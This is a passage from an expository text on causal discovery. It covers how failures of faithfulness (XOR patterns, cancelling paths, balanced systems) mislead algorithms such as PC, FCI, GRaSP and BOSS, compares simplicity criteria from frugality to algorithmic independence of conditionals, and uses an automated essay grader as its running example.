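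All three pairs among C, D and Ŷ are then independent, so PC and FCI delete every edge in the first round of tests. Yet switching an essay's spelling with the dictionary held fixed changes its chance of a high grade by 60 percentage points. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or") because the outcome depends on whether two binary inputs differ.

XOR violates adjacency faithfulness, which requires joined variables to be dependent whatever else we condition on. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) proposes *2-adjacency faithfulness* to cover such cases. It allows two joined variables X and Y to fail the usual requirement if they form a suitable trio with a variable Z from the *Markov blanket* of X, which contains X's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Any two members of the trio must be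 dependent given the third, whatever other variables we also condition on, and X must fail the usual requirement with Y and with Z. Spelling, dictionary and grade form such a trio.

Marx and colleagues prove that every such trio contains a collider. The dependences within the trio are not enough to identify which member it is, but a fourth variable can help. If the school sometimes switched the dictionary check off at random, the on/off setting would be associated with the grade but not with C or D, which would identify the grade as the collider. Knowing that Ŷ causes no feature would also identify it, without the fourth variable, because a collider at C or D would need an arrow from Ŷ. Both arguments assume that the log includes every common cause.

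Marx and colleagues modified an existing algorithm, Grow and Shrink, to find trios. The original builds the Markov blanket of a chosen variable by adding any variable that the chosen one still depends on given those already included, then removing any that have become redundant. The modified version also tries variables in pairs. With 50 features, each round has 1,225 pairs to consider, so the weaker assumption requires many more tests. Marx and colleagues prove the modified algorithm correct under 2-adjacency faithfulness and a related condition on colliders.

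Marx and colleagues cite experiments by Sejdinovic and colleagues as evidence that finite data can reveal such trios. The experiments used two independent normal variables and a third variable with a random magnitude and the same sign as their product. Kernel tests, which can detect nonlinear dependence, usually found no dependence between pairs but reliably found the dependence among all three. Looking at trios might not be enough if an outcome depended on the combination of three features at once.

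How often XOR-like failures occur depends on how often the inputs are balanced. If 70% of essays were graded with the British dictionary, 72% of British-spelled essays would get a high grade and only 48% of American-spelled ones, so spelling and grade would be visibly dependent. The dictionary setting would still look unrelated to the grade if half the essays used each spelling. Martinelli, Soares-Pinto and Rodrigues (2022), in *Shaking the causal tree*, argue that such violations need not be rare. They add a third input that can override the XOR, and show that one cause remains independent of the outcome however often the override applies. But their example still requires another input to be exactly balanced, so the measure-zero argument still applies. The better reason to expect balance is that people create it, for instance by alternating between two settings or collecting equally many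 cases of each kind.

In simulations of larger systems, Martinelli and colleagues found that pairs of variables stayed independent when each variable took part in only one interaction among three or more. When variables could take part in many overlapping interactions, dependences between pairs reappeared. This suggests, but does not show, that a large network combining its inputs in many ways would rarely hide a feature as completely as a single XOR does.

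### Systems that maintain a balance

The measure-zero argument relies on parameters being random draws. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares it to arguing that we should never meet a rational number because the rationals have measure zero among the reals. We meet them constantly because we do not get our numbers by random draws. Similarly, many systems that scientists study survive only because certain effects in them balance.

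Andersen's main example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where the water's salinity changes with tides and seasons. External salinity affects the salinity inside the slug's muscle cells in several ways, and two ion pumps together offset the change. Over the range the slug normally encounters, internal salinity is independent of external salinity, even though external salinity causally affects it. Slugs with poorly matched pumps would have died, so natural selection made balanced parameters common.

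Some defenders of causal discovery require independences to persist when parameters change, which would rule out a one-off coincidence. The slug's independence does persist, because the pumps adjust. Andersen adds that an approximate balance misleads an investigator as much as an exact one, because the investigator can't tell them apart without already knowing the causal structure. The philosopher Weinberger notes a related objection from Cartwright and Hoover, that cancellation is likely when a policymaker tries to bring it about. According to Martinelli and colleagues, Weinberger himself thinks a defence of faithfulness should rest on modelling assumptions suited to the context, not on claims about how often it fails.

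Developers of a predictor can be in the policymaker's position. One common fairness requirement, *demographic parity*, asks that a predictor's outputs be independent of a protected attribute such as sex or first language. Let A be +1 for pupils who write in a second language and −1 for the rest, with half the pupils in each group. Suppose that E = 0.6A plus noise, so second-language pupils make more errors, and that the grader computes

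Ŷ = −0.5E + cA + noise.

Substituting for E gives A a total coefficient of c − 0.3. Training that enforces parity must therefore set c to 0.3, which offsets the spelling penalty for second-language pupils. If the gap in errors narrowed, retraining would lower c to match, so the independence would persist, as it does for the slug.

The log now shows the same pattern as the length example. A and Ŷ are independent, and each is dependent on E, so FCI returns A o→ E ↔ Ŷ. An auditor who trusted this graph would conclude that the grader uses neither first language nor spelling. In fact it uses both, and it uses first language to equalise the groups. Developers often add parity as a penalty that training only partly satisfies. If training reached nine tenths of the offset, the correlation between A and Ŷ would be about 0.05, and the auditor would need about 2,800 essays to have an 80% chance of detecting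 it.

This example is a calculation, so the claim that real training would behave this way is an inference. A grader could also achieve parity by ignoring spelling, and then the independence between A and Ŷ would be faithful. Offsetting seems more likely wherever spelling helps predict the teachers' marks, because it keeps that information and so reduces accuracy less.

Cancellation can arise without any fairness requirement. The grader from the beginning of this section computes 0.4L − 0.5E, which equals −0.5(E − 0.8L). It marks an essay down for having more errors than is usual for its length, which is a sensible way to grade and removes the score's correlation with length by construction. Any predictor that adjusts one feature for another in this way produces the same independence.

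Ordinary training can lead to such an adjustment too. If Y is the teacher's grade, the predictor with the smallest possible squared error is the average of Y given the text. Averaging again over all texts of a given length shows that

E[Ŷ | L] = E[Y | L],

where E[ · ] stands for an average and not for spelling errors. If teachers' grades are on average the same at every length, an ideal grader's grades are too, even if it penalises errors and long essays contain more of them. Something else in the grader must then offset the penalty. The equation holds for an ideal predictor. That trained networks come close enough to it for such cancellations to be common is an inference from the training objective, not a measurement, and it leaves open whether paths between a network's internal parts also cancel.

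### Detectable failures and triangles

An investigator can detect some failures of faithfulness without knowing the true graph, because they leave a contradiction in the data. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) splits the condition into weaker parts and shows that some of them are testable. A failure is detectable if no DAG has exactly the independences in the data. XOR is detectable because the only graph that makes spelling, dictionary and grade pairwise independent has no edges, and that graph wrongly implies that spelling and grade are independent given the dictionary. The Conservative PC algorithm of Ramsey and colleagues uses another kind of contradiction, in which two variables are independent both with and without conditioning on the variable between them.

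The cancellation between length and spelling produces no contradiction, because its independences are exactly those of L → E ← Ŷ. The data are therefore faithful to a wrong graph. Conservative PC would still mark E as a collider, because L and Ŷ are independent without conditioning and dependent given E, as a collider implies. Marx and colleagues describe the same structure in a well-known example by Hesslow. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the effects cancelled, pills and thrombosis would both appear to be causes of pregnancy. Two-adjacency faithfulness does not help here, because pills and pregnancy are already dependent as a pair.

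Triangles, in which arrows join all three pairs of variables, matter because they can hide a failure of faithfulness. Deleting one edge leaves two that meet at the third variable, and a collider there can account for the independence. A longer loop does not hide the failure in this way. Suppose the school also logged U, the number of words missing from the grader's dictionary, and spelling errors affected the grade only through U. The true graph would then be L → E → U → Ŷ with L → Ŷ added, and the effects of length could still cancel. The search would delete L – Ŷ, then L – U given E, then E – Ŷ given L and U. The conditioning sets it recorded would rule out colliders at both E and U. Under faithfulness, the remaining path L – E – U – Ŷ would then make L and Ŷ dependent, but they are independent, so recording U makes the failure detectable.

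Zhang and Spirtes therefore single out *triangle faithfulness* as the part that an investigator must assume. It extends the two rules of orientation faithfulness to triangles. In the length example, E is not a collider between L and Ŷ, so L and Ŷ would have to be dependent without conditioning on E. If triangle faithfulness and the Markov condition hold, and no arrow in the true graph is superfluous, every other failure of faithfulness is detectable. Assuming less may also help in practice. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer allowed both adjacency and orientation faithfulness to fail, and made PC more robust by combining it with parts of a method that scores whole graphs. In their simulations, this helped even without exact violations, since near violations also cause errors in finite samples.

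Background knowledge can also expose a cancelling triangle. The graph L → E ← Ŷ requires the grade to cause spelling errors, which the school knows is false. If the school could also rule out hidden common causes, no possible graph would fit the independences, and it would know that faithfulness had failed. Uhler and colleagues observe that when the causal order is known, the search becomes ordinary estimation and doesn't need faithfulness. Here, regressing Ŷ on L and E would recover 0.4 and −0.5. FCI misses the contradiction because it allows hidden common causes, so it can replace the impossible arrow from grade to spelling with E ↔ Ŷ. But if the school used the regression and the log omitted quality of argument, the estimated effect of length would include the argument's effect.

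Spirtes and Zhang's *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* (2014) responds to the impossibility result of Robins and colleagues with *k-triangle-faithfulness*. Roughly, this condition requires the correlation between two variables in a triangle to be at least a fixed fraction k of the direct effect between them. This makes uniformly consistent estimation possible for some features of the graph, although Uhler and colleagues note that the procedure must sometimes return "undecidable". When the penalty on errors was 0.45, length had a direct effect of 0.4 on grade and a total effect of 0.04, so the condition holds for that pair only if k is at most 0.1. The investigator has to choose k in advance and cannot tell whether it was small enough from a log in which length and grade look independent.

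## Simplicity measured by edges or parameters

Faithfulness requires the true graph to imply every independence in the log, so one cancellation is enough to break it. Several weaker assumptions compare graphs with one another instead. Among the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, they reject any that is more complicated than it needs to be, and they differ in how they measure complication. In rising order of strength, four of them are:

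- *SGS-minimality*, named after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines: removing any arrow from the true graph would make it violate the Markov condition.
- *P-minimality*, named after Pearl: no other graph that satisfies the Markov condition implies all the independences that the true graph implies and at least one more.
- *Frugality*: no graph that satisfies the Markov condition has fewer arrows than the true one.
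- *Unique frugality*: the true graph is frugal, and every other frugal graph is Markov equivalent to it. Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, called this the sparsest Markov representation.

Lam sets out how these conditions relate:

faithfulness ⟹ unique frugality ⟹ frugality ⟹ P-minimality ⟹ SGS-minimality

None of the arrows reverses. Adjacency and orientation faithfulness, taken together, fall between faithfulness and unique frugality.

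SGS-minimality rules out very few graphs. Suppose length L and spelling errors E are independent of each other and both affect the grade Ŷ. The graph with arrows L → Ŷ, Ŷ → E and L → E is wrong, but it is SGS-minimal, because removing any arrow would imply an independence that doesn't hold in the log. P-minimality rules it out, because L → Ŷ ← E implies that length and errors are independent, while the three-arrow graph implies no independences.

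Lam, Andrews and Ramsey (2022), in *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm*, proved that faithfulness holds exactly when the true graph is P-minimal and all P-minimal graphs are Markov equivalent. One direction is immediate, because a faithful graph implies every independence in the data, and any other graph that does so is equivalent to it. For the other direction, suppose the true graph is P-minimal but fails to imply some independence in the data. There is always a graph that implies only that independence. Either this graph is P-minimal or some P-minimal graph implies that independence and others, so there is a P-minimal graph that is not equivalent to the true one. When faithfulness fails, therefore, P-minimality either excludes the true graph or also admits a graph that is not equivalent to it, in which case another criterion is needed to choose between them.

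### What fewer arrows can and cannot recover

Frugality gives the correct answer in a case that Lam describes, which fits the essay grader. Suppose typing an essay (K) increases both its length (L) and its errors (E), and length has no effect on errors. Length raises the grade (Ŷ) and errors lower it, and the two effects of typing on the grade cancel. The true graph is a diamond, K → L → Ŷ and K → E → Ŷ. It implies that K and Ŷ are independent given L and E, and that L and E are independent given K. In the log, K and Ŷ are also independent without conditioning, which violates faithfulness.

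PC deletes the correct two edges here but then gives the edge between L and Ŷ conflicting directions. It makes L a collider between K and Ŷ because it recorded the empty set for that pair, and this needs an arrow from Ŷ to L. It also makes Ŷ a collider between L and E because it recorded {K} for them, and this needs an arrow from L to Ŷ. Frugality selects the diamond and the graphs equivalent to it, all of which contain L → Ŷ and E → Ŷ. Only two of the six pairs are ever independent, so no graph that satisfies the Markov condition can have fewer than four arrows, and all those with four are equivalent to the diamond. P-minimality would also have allowed a graph with five arrows that implies only that K and Ŷ are independent.

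Sometimes the sparsest graphs are not equivalent. In the previous section, recording the number U of words missing from the grader's dictionary made a cancellation detectable. The true graph, L → E → U → Ŷ with L → Ŷ added, has the same pattern as an example that Lam takes from Forster and co-authors. The graph L → U ← Ŷ, with U → E and L → E added, also has four arrows and satisfies the Markov condition, so frugality gives no reason to prefer either one.

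Preferring the graph with fewer edges does worse when the effects of length and spelling errors cancel in the original three-column log. The true graph has three arrows, one more than L → E ← Ŷ. The smaller graph also implies that length and grade are independent, which the true graph does not, so the true graph is not even P-minimal. The table compares these cases with the grader that used a British or American dictionary, where spelling and dictionary mattered only in combination.

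| Case | True graph P-minimal? | Frugal? | Uniquely frugal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, with cancelling effects through length and errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length and errors cancel, with unknown words recorded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spelling and dictionary matter only in combination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length and errors cancel, three columns only | No | No | No |

In the last case, frugality fails without producing a contradiction in the data that would reveal the failure. Lam points out that some graph is always the sparsest, so a search for it always returns an answer. A failure of unique frugality, however, can show up as a tie for sparsest.

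The school knows that the grade causes no feature. If it can also rule out hidden common causes, this knowledge fixes every failure in the table. Among graphs with no arrow leaving Ŷ, the three-arrow triangle is the sparsest that fits the three-column log. The restriction also excludes the competitor in the tie, which contains Ŷ → U, and the two graphs that tie with the true one in the dictionary case.

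However, the search for few arrows contributes little to these repairs. Once Ŷ comes last, SGS-minimality alone determines which arrows enter it, provided that every combination of feature values can occur. A feature has an arrow to Ŷ if and only if the two are dependent given all the other features, which a sufficiently flexible regression would test. Frugality then affects only the arrows among the features.

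If hidden common causes are possible, choosing the graph with the fewest edges again gives the wrong answer, because L → E ↔ Ŷ has two edges and the triangle has three. Lam expects the ordering of the assumptions to carry over to graphs that allow for hidden variables, but this counterexample would carry over too.

### Searching through orders of the variables

Checking every DAG to find the sparsest is impractical, so Raskutti and Uhler proposed searching through orders of the variables. Their *sparsest permutation* algorithm builds one graph from each possible order. It draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. Each graph satisfies the Markov condition and is SGS-minimal if the distribution meets a mild condition, which holds whenever every combination of values is possible. The algorithm keeps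 the graphs with the fewest arrows.

The log's three columns can be ordered in six ways. Length and grade are independent, so the order L, Ŷ, E gives no arrow between them and one arrow from each to E. The order Ŷ, L, E also gives two arrows, and the other four orders give three. The time order changes the answer because the two orders with Ŷ last are among those four.

With n variables there are n! orders, or 362,880 for nine variables and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Lam and colleagues put the practical limit for searching every order at about nine variables. Their algorithm, GRaSP, starts from one order and improves it. It picks an arrow from X to Y in the current graph and moves Y in front of X, together with any ancestors of Y between them. It then rebuilds the graph and looks for a series of such moves that leads to a graph with fewer edges.

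GRaSP has three tiers, which differ in the arrows the search may pick. The lowest tier uses only arrows whose reversal leaves the graph Markov equivalent. Lam and colleagues showed that this tier needs full faithfulness, although the developers of an equivalent algorithm had believed that theirs could do without it. In the typing example, a lowest-tier search that began at the five-arrow competitor would never leave it. The middle tier also allows an arrow from X to Y if it is the only directed path from X to Y, and the highest tier allows any arrow. Each higher tier finds the right class under a weaker assumption.

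BOSS, a later algorithm described in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs* (Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues, 2023), makes simpler moves. It takes each variable in turn, tries it at every position in the order, and leaves it where the graph scores best, repeating this until no move helps. To build a graph from an order, it chooses each variable's parents from the variables before it. It adds whichever one most improves the score until no addition helps, then removes any that have become unnecessary. Storing the intermediate scores avoids most of the repeated computation.

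Andrews and colleagues compared BOSS with GRaSP, PC, fGES and DAGMA on simulated data. fGES is a fast version of a search that adds and removes edges to improve a score, and DAGMA finds a graph by gradient-based optimisation. The table gives average results for random graphs of 100 variables, each joined to ten others on average, with 1,000 records.

| Algorithm | Reported edges that are real | Real edges found | Real arrows found | Seconds |
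|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 99% | 81% | 78% | 3.2 |
| GRaSP | 99% | 80% | 78% | 4.5 |
| fGES | 93% | 57% | 48% | 0.3 |
| PC | 100% | 51% | 24% | 0.3 |
| DAGMA | 100% | 41% | 35% | 34 |

BOSS's advantage over PC is larger in denser graphs. With two neighbours per variable, PC found 76% of the edges and BOSS found 82%. With twenty, PC found 27% and BOSS found 78%, although BOSS took 18 seconds and PC took less than one. In another simulation with 1,000 variables and twenty neighbours each, BOSS found 80% of the edges, and 97% of the edges it reported were real.

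Andrews and colleagues conjecture that BOSS does well because near violations of faithfulness affect it less. This is plausible, because their simulations drew effects uniformly from −1 to 1, as Uhler and colleagues did when they found such violations to be common. But their proof that BOSS converges on the right class assumes faithfulness and requires a final pruning step, which they left out of these tests because it did not seem to help. The simulated data in the table were also linear with normal noise and had no hidden common causes, most kinds of which BOSS can't handle.

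### Counting parameters

In these tests GRaSP and BOSS did not count arrows directly. They used the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which in one common form is

BIC = ln(maximum likelihood) − (k / 2) ln n,

where k is the number of free parameters in the model, n is the number of records, and a higher score is better. (Andrews and colleagues doubled the penalty.) In linear models with normal noise, each arrow has one coefficient, so counting parameters comes to the same thing as counting arrows.

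Near-cancellation is still a problem when graphs are scored. With 200 essays and an effect of −0.45 from errors to grade, as in an earlier example, going from L → E ← Ŷ to the true triangle raises the log-likelihood by about 0.7 on average but increases the penalty by 2.6, so the wrong graph gets the better BIC score. The two graphs score equally at about 1,000 essays. If the school rules out hidden common causes and arrows from the grade, any graph that lacks one of the triangle's arrows has a log-likelihood at least 30 lower, and 200 essays are more than enough.

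Counting arrows and counting parameters can rank graphs differently when variables take a few distinct values. This is because a variable with r values needs r − 1 free probabilities for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. *Parameter minimality* is the assumption that no graph satisfying the Markov condition has fewer parameters than the true one.

Counting parameters can break ties between graphs with the same number of arrows. In the earlier example where extra time T lengthened only medium essays, the true chain T → L → Ŷ and the collider T → L ← Ŷ both satisfy the Markov condition and have two arrows. If T and Ŷ have two values each and L has three, the chain needs 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 = 8 parameters and the collider needs 1 + 1 + 2 × 4 = 10, so parameter minimality selects the chain without using the time order.

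Counting parameters can also conflict with frugality, since Lam constructs a distribution over five variables for which the graph with the fewest edges is not the one with the fewest parameters. In the grader example, let K, M and N record whether an essay was typed, has a title and has a bibliography. L records whether it is long, and the grade Ŷ is low, middling or high. Typing affects length, and all four features affect the grade, but typing's direct effect on the grade cancels its effect through length.

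- The sparser graph is the one that generated the data. It has five arrows, K → L and one from each feature to Ŷ. K, M and N need one parameter each, L needs 2, and Ŷ needs 2 × 16 = 32, which makes 37.
- The denser graph has six arrows. M and N point to Ŷ, and K, M, N and Ŷ all point to L. K, M and N again need one each, Ŷ needs 2 × 4 = 8, and L needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24, which makes 35.

Both graphs satisfy the Markov condition, so with enough data they fit equally well. Frugality selects the first graph, while BIC selects the second by a margin of ln n. BIC approximates the log of the data's probability under a model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. With 10,000 essays, this margin therefore corresponds to a factor of 10,000 in favour of a graph in which the grade affects the essay's length.

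Which graph BIC selects depends on how finely the log records the grade. If the school merged two of the three grades, both graphs would still satisfy the Markov condition, but the sparser one would need 21 parameters and the denser one 23, so BIC would select the sparser graph. Merging them would change nothing about the grader, which makes it hard to treat the parameter count as evidence about causes.

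Anyone who uses such a search on categorical data therefore has to choose which kind of simplicity to assume, and Lam does not think either is better for every purpose. Models with fewer parameters are less prone to overfitting, and for a wide range of model families BIC is *consistent*, meaning that as the log grows, it gives the highest score to a graph that satisfies the Markov condition with the fewest parameters. Counting arrows takes less work and makes sense even without a specified family of distributions, but it requires independence tests to decide which graphs satisfy the Markov condition. In the school's case, the investigator does not have to choose because the time order excludes the denser graph, but a similar conflict among the features themselves would still require a choice.

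### Why the simpler graph should be the true one

A preference for simple graphs needs some connection with the truth. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, look for one without assuming faithfulness or any substitute for it. They assume only the Markov condition and independent records from a single distribution. No method can then find the right class in every case, because the cancelling triangle and L → E ← Ŷ can produce the same distribution, and a method that is right about one will be wrong about the other. Lin and Zhang ask which cases a good method should give up. They propose four standards that a method can still meet:

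- Where it converges on the truth, it does so with probability one, settling on the right class and staying there.
- For each class, the cases where it fails are *nowhere dense*, meaning that every small region of cases contains a smaller region with no failures.
- No other method converges in all the same cases and in some others too.
- Where its probability of error is low, it can be kept low under small changes to the distribution.

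They prove that at least one method has all four properties, and that every such method converges on the truth only when P-minimality holds. Investigators who want these properties must therefore act as if they assumed P-minimality, whether or not they believe it.

The essay grader example shows roughly why. Suppose a method converged on the triangle for one distribution in which the effects of length cancel. To be stable under small changes, it would have to do the same for all similar distributions with such a cancellation. But L → E ← Ŷ could have produced any of those distributions, so the method would fail in a whole region of cases for that graph, violating the second standard.

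This argument concerns where a method can succeed, and it doesn't make P-minimality likely to be true. If a grader marks errors relative to length, its log is one of the cases where the method is allowed to fail, and more essays will only make the method more likely to return the wrong graph. These cases form a nowhere dense set, but Boeken and colleagues' example implies that such a set need not be small. Lin and Zhang leave open whether some method could meet a higher standard.

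Their result does not extend to frugality, since in the typing example both the diamond and its five-arrow competitor are P-minimal. It also applies only to an investigator with no background knowledge. If the school can rule out hidden common causes and arrows out of the grade, L → E ← Ŷ is no longer possible, and the method can keep the triangle.

Forster and co-authors defend frugality directly, in an argument that Lam reports. If we order a graph's variables so that causes come before effects, each missing arrow gives one *basic independence*: the later variable is independent of the earlier one given the later one's direct causes. A graph with fewer arrows has more basic independences, so the frugal graph accounts for the largest number of them in the data.

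Lam objects that the argument for frugality counts every independence equally. If all variables have two values, the independence of X and Y amounts to one equation between probabilities, but their independence given a third variable amounts to two. In the example with 37 and 35 parameters, the sparser graph has five basic independences and the denser one has four. But an unrestricted distribution over those variables has 47 free probabilities, so the sparser graph imposes 10 equations and the denser one imposes 12. Lam has shown that a graph with the fewest parameters always accounts for the largest number of basic equations. Counting equations instead of independences therefore turns the argument for frugality into an argument for parameter minimality.

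Both versions treat an independence that the graph does not imply as a coincidence, and prefer the graph with the fewest such coincidences. That is reasonable if nothing outside the graph could have produced the independence. But the objective used to train a predictor can produce one by favouring effects that cancel, and no arrow between length, errors and grade represents that objective.

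## Simplicity measured by shortest description

The number of arrows or parameters in a causal graph doesn't depend on the parameters' values. A grader whose coefficients cancel has as many parameters as one whose coefficients don't, but its shortest complete description can be shorter because one coefficient can be calculated from the others. Some researchers have proposed the length of the shortest complete description as the right measure of a causal graph's simplicity.

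### Information in single objects

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(s) of a string s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. The string "01" repeated a thousand times has 2,000 digits, but a program far shorter than 2,000 bits can print it with a loop. A record of 2,000 coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than the record itself. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible records have a program more than ten bits shorter than the record.

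The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Two copies of the same 2,000 tosses share about 2,000 bits, while the records of two separate series share almost none. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) describe two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π, beginning 11001001. Someone who didn't recognize the digits would think it obvious that the two had communicated. But a short program prints the digits, so K(x) is small and the two strings share only a few bits, however many digits match.

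If two objects share a lot of information, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that one influenced the other or that something else influenced both. Their *algorithmic Markov condition* extends this to a causal graph whose variables are single objects, such as texts. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares no further information with anything that is not its effect. If one pupil copies an essay from a friend and a third pupil copies that copy, the first and third essays have nothing in common beyond what is in the second. An equivalent form is

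K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*),

where paⱼ* is the shortest description of the direct causes of xⱼ, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. These equations hold only up to a constant, which does not grow with the strings but does depend on the programming language.

### From strings to mechanisms

An investigator can estimate distributions from a log of essays because it contains many cases. In the product form of the causal Markov condition, each factor P(variable | direct causes) describes a *mechanism*. If X causes Y, one can picture a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns them into values of Y. If knowing the source's distribution P(X) shortened the description of the machine P(Y | X), the values passing from one to the other couldn't explain this, so something must connect the designs of the source and the machine.

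Janzing and Schölkopf prefer graphs that need no such extra connection. Their postulate, the *algorithmic independence of conditionals*, accepts a graph only if

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σⱼ K(P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)),

again up to a constant, where PAⱼ stands for the direct causes of Xⱼ. They credit Lemeire and Dirkx with formulating it first. The right-hand side cannot be much smaller than the left, because the mechanisms together determine the joint distribution. It is larger when the mechanisms share information, since separate descriptions then repeat something. Some graph always has the fewest arrows, but it can happen that no graph meets this condition. Janzing and Schölkopf would then reject every DAG on the recorded variables and suspect a hidden common cause, selection bias or a causal cycle.

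### The cost of a cancellation

Let a be the direct effect of length L on the grade Ŷ, b the effect of length on spelling errors E, and c the effect of errors on the grade. The two paths from length to grade cancel when a = −bc. If each coefficient takes d bits to write down, describing the three separately takes 3d bits. But when the paths cancel, b and c determine a, so about 2d bits are enough, plus a few for the rule "multiply and change the sign". With 20 bits per coefficient, that is about 40 bits instead of 60. The coefficient b describes how pupils write, and a and c describe how the grader works, so two supposedly separate mechanisms share d bits. The postulate therefore rejects the triangle formed by L → E → Ŷ and L → Ŷ.

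If the cancellation is real, however, the triangle is the true graph, and the postulate rejects it in favor of the wrong graph L → E ← Ŷ. Suppose the columns are in their original units, and the variance of L and the two noise variances also take d bits each. The triangle then has six numbers, but any two of its three coefficients determine the third, so describing them separately wastes d bits. The wrong graph has only five numbers: the variances of L and Ŷ, two coefficients and one noise variance. Describing these separately wastes nothing, so the wrong graph satisfies the postulate, just as it satisfied faithfulness and frugality.

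The result is more useful if the school can rule out hidden common causes and arrows leaving the grade. Every remaining graph that satisfies the Markov condition then gives a description d bits longer than necessary, which suggests that something shaped the grader to fit the pupils' writing. *Inference of Graphical Causal Models* (Lemeire and Steenhaut, 2010) suggests that when several mechanisms can be described more briefly together than separately, a "meta-mechanism" may govern them. That conclusion would be correct if somebody had adjusted the grader to remove the correlation between length and grade.

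Knowing about a near-cancellation saves fewer bits than knowing about an exact one. When errors lowered the grade by 0.45 instead of 0.5, length had a direct effect of 0.4 and an indirect effect of −0.36. Knowing that the two nearly offset each other narrows the direct effect to a range about 0.08 wide. If the direct effect could otherwise have been anywhere between 0 and 1, this saves less than four bits. If errors lower the grade by 0.49, the saving is about six bits.

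### The case for replacing faithfulness

Lemeire and Janzing (2013) argue in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals* that the postulate should replace faithfulness. Both conditions reject a graph when the distribution would be an odd coincidence under it, but they define such coincidences differently. Faithfulness can reject a graph merely because one mechanism is simple, for instance because one variable is a fixed function of another. The postulate allows each mechanism to be arbitrarily simple, and only a match between different mechanisms counts against the graph.

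The two conditions also assume different things about how parameters get their values. The measure-zero argument for faithfulness relies on a smooth distribution over parameters, which gives each value zero probability. Lemeire and Janzing instead use Solomonoff's *universal prior*, which gives an object x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). Values with short descriptions, such as 0 and 1/2, then have substantial probability. Effects of exactly zero are therefore plausible without the separate justification that the measure-zero argument needed.

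Under the same prior, the information two objects share measures the evidence that they have a common origin. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016) explain in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* that the probability of two objects is proportional to 2^(−K(x)−K(y)) if they were produced separately and 2^(−K(x, y)) if they were produced together. Ignoring constants, each shared bit doubles the odds of a common origin. A 20-bit match between pupils and grader would multiply those odds by about a million.

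### Which extra independences the postulate allows

Janzing and Schölkopf report that Lemeire and Dirkx had already derived faithfulness from the postulate. Lemeire (2016), in *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, shows that the derivation needs further conditions. If one parameter is a function of parameters in other mechanisms, the graph violates the postulate only if stating that function takes fewer bits than stating the parameter. The coefficients in the earlier example, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, take so few bits to state that their cancellation saves almost none. The cancellation would therefore not violate the postulate, though a trained grader would seldom have such round coefficients.

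Even when all the parameters are complex, Lemeire finds that a single mechanism can produce an independence that the graph does not imply in three ways:

- *Non-minimal graphs.* The graph includes an arrow that makes no difference, such as one from spelling to a grade that ignores spelling.
- *Deterministic relations.* Suppose the grader sorts essays into short, medium and long by word count and uses only this band. The band affects the grade, but it is independent of the grade given the word count, which already fixes the band. The word count is also independent of the grade given the band, so PC deletes both edges to the grade.
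- *Proportional conditionals.* Two causes of the same effect can stay independent even when we condition on that effect. Suppose short essays without a title get low, middling and high grades with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and long ones with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At either length, a title halves the chance of a low grade, leaves that of a middling grade alone and raises that of a high grade by half. If titles are equally common at both lengths, length and title are also independent among essays with the same grade.

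Apart from these cases, Lemeire proves that independent mechanisms with complex parameters imply faithfulness when the variables are discrete. The proof assumes that a constraint linking several mechanisms cannot be restated more simply as separate constraints on each mechanism.

The grader with a British and an American dictionary illustrates the other condition, that parameters be complex. Spelling and grade looked independent because half the essays went through each dictionary. Lemeire works through a similar XOR and concludes that it satisfies the postulate, because 1/2 has such a short description that deriving it from the other mechanism saves nothing. An uneven split could violate the postulate. If British spelling raised the chance of a high grade by 60 percentage points under one dictionary and lowered it by 37 under the other, spelling would look irrelevant only if about 38.1%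 of essays went through the first. If those figures had many more digits and the share matched them exactly, deriving the share from them would save bits, and the graph would violate the postulate.

| Source of the independence | Example | Faithfulness | Independence of conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph | Spelling has no arrow to the grade | Accepts | Accepts |
| One mechanism | Length bands, or titles with proportional effects | Rejects | Accepts |
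| Simple values in different mechanisms | An even split between dictionaries | Rejects | Accepts |
| Matching complex values in different mechanisms | Effects of length and errors cancel | Rejects | Rejects |

The postulate can also break the tie that frugality left in the dictionary case. Suppose the grader gives high grades to a share p of essays that match the dictionary and a share q of the others, where p and q take d bits each. The even splits take almost no bits to describe, so the true graph needs about 2d bits. A rival graph in which spelling and grade both point to the dictionary needs three numbers: the share of high grades, the share of matches among high grades, and the share of matches among other grades. Describing these separately takes about 3d bits, but any two of them determine the third, because exactly half of all essays must match. The rival therefore uses d bits more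 than necessary and fails the postulate. In Lemeire's own example, q equals 1 − p, so all three possible colliders need d bits and remain tied.

### Choosing a direction

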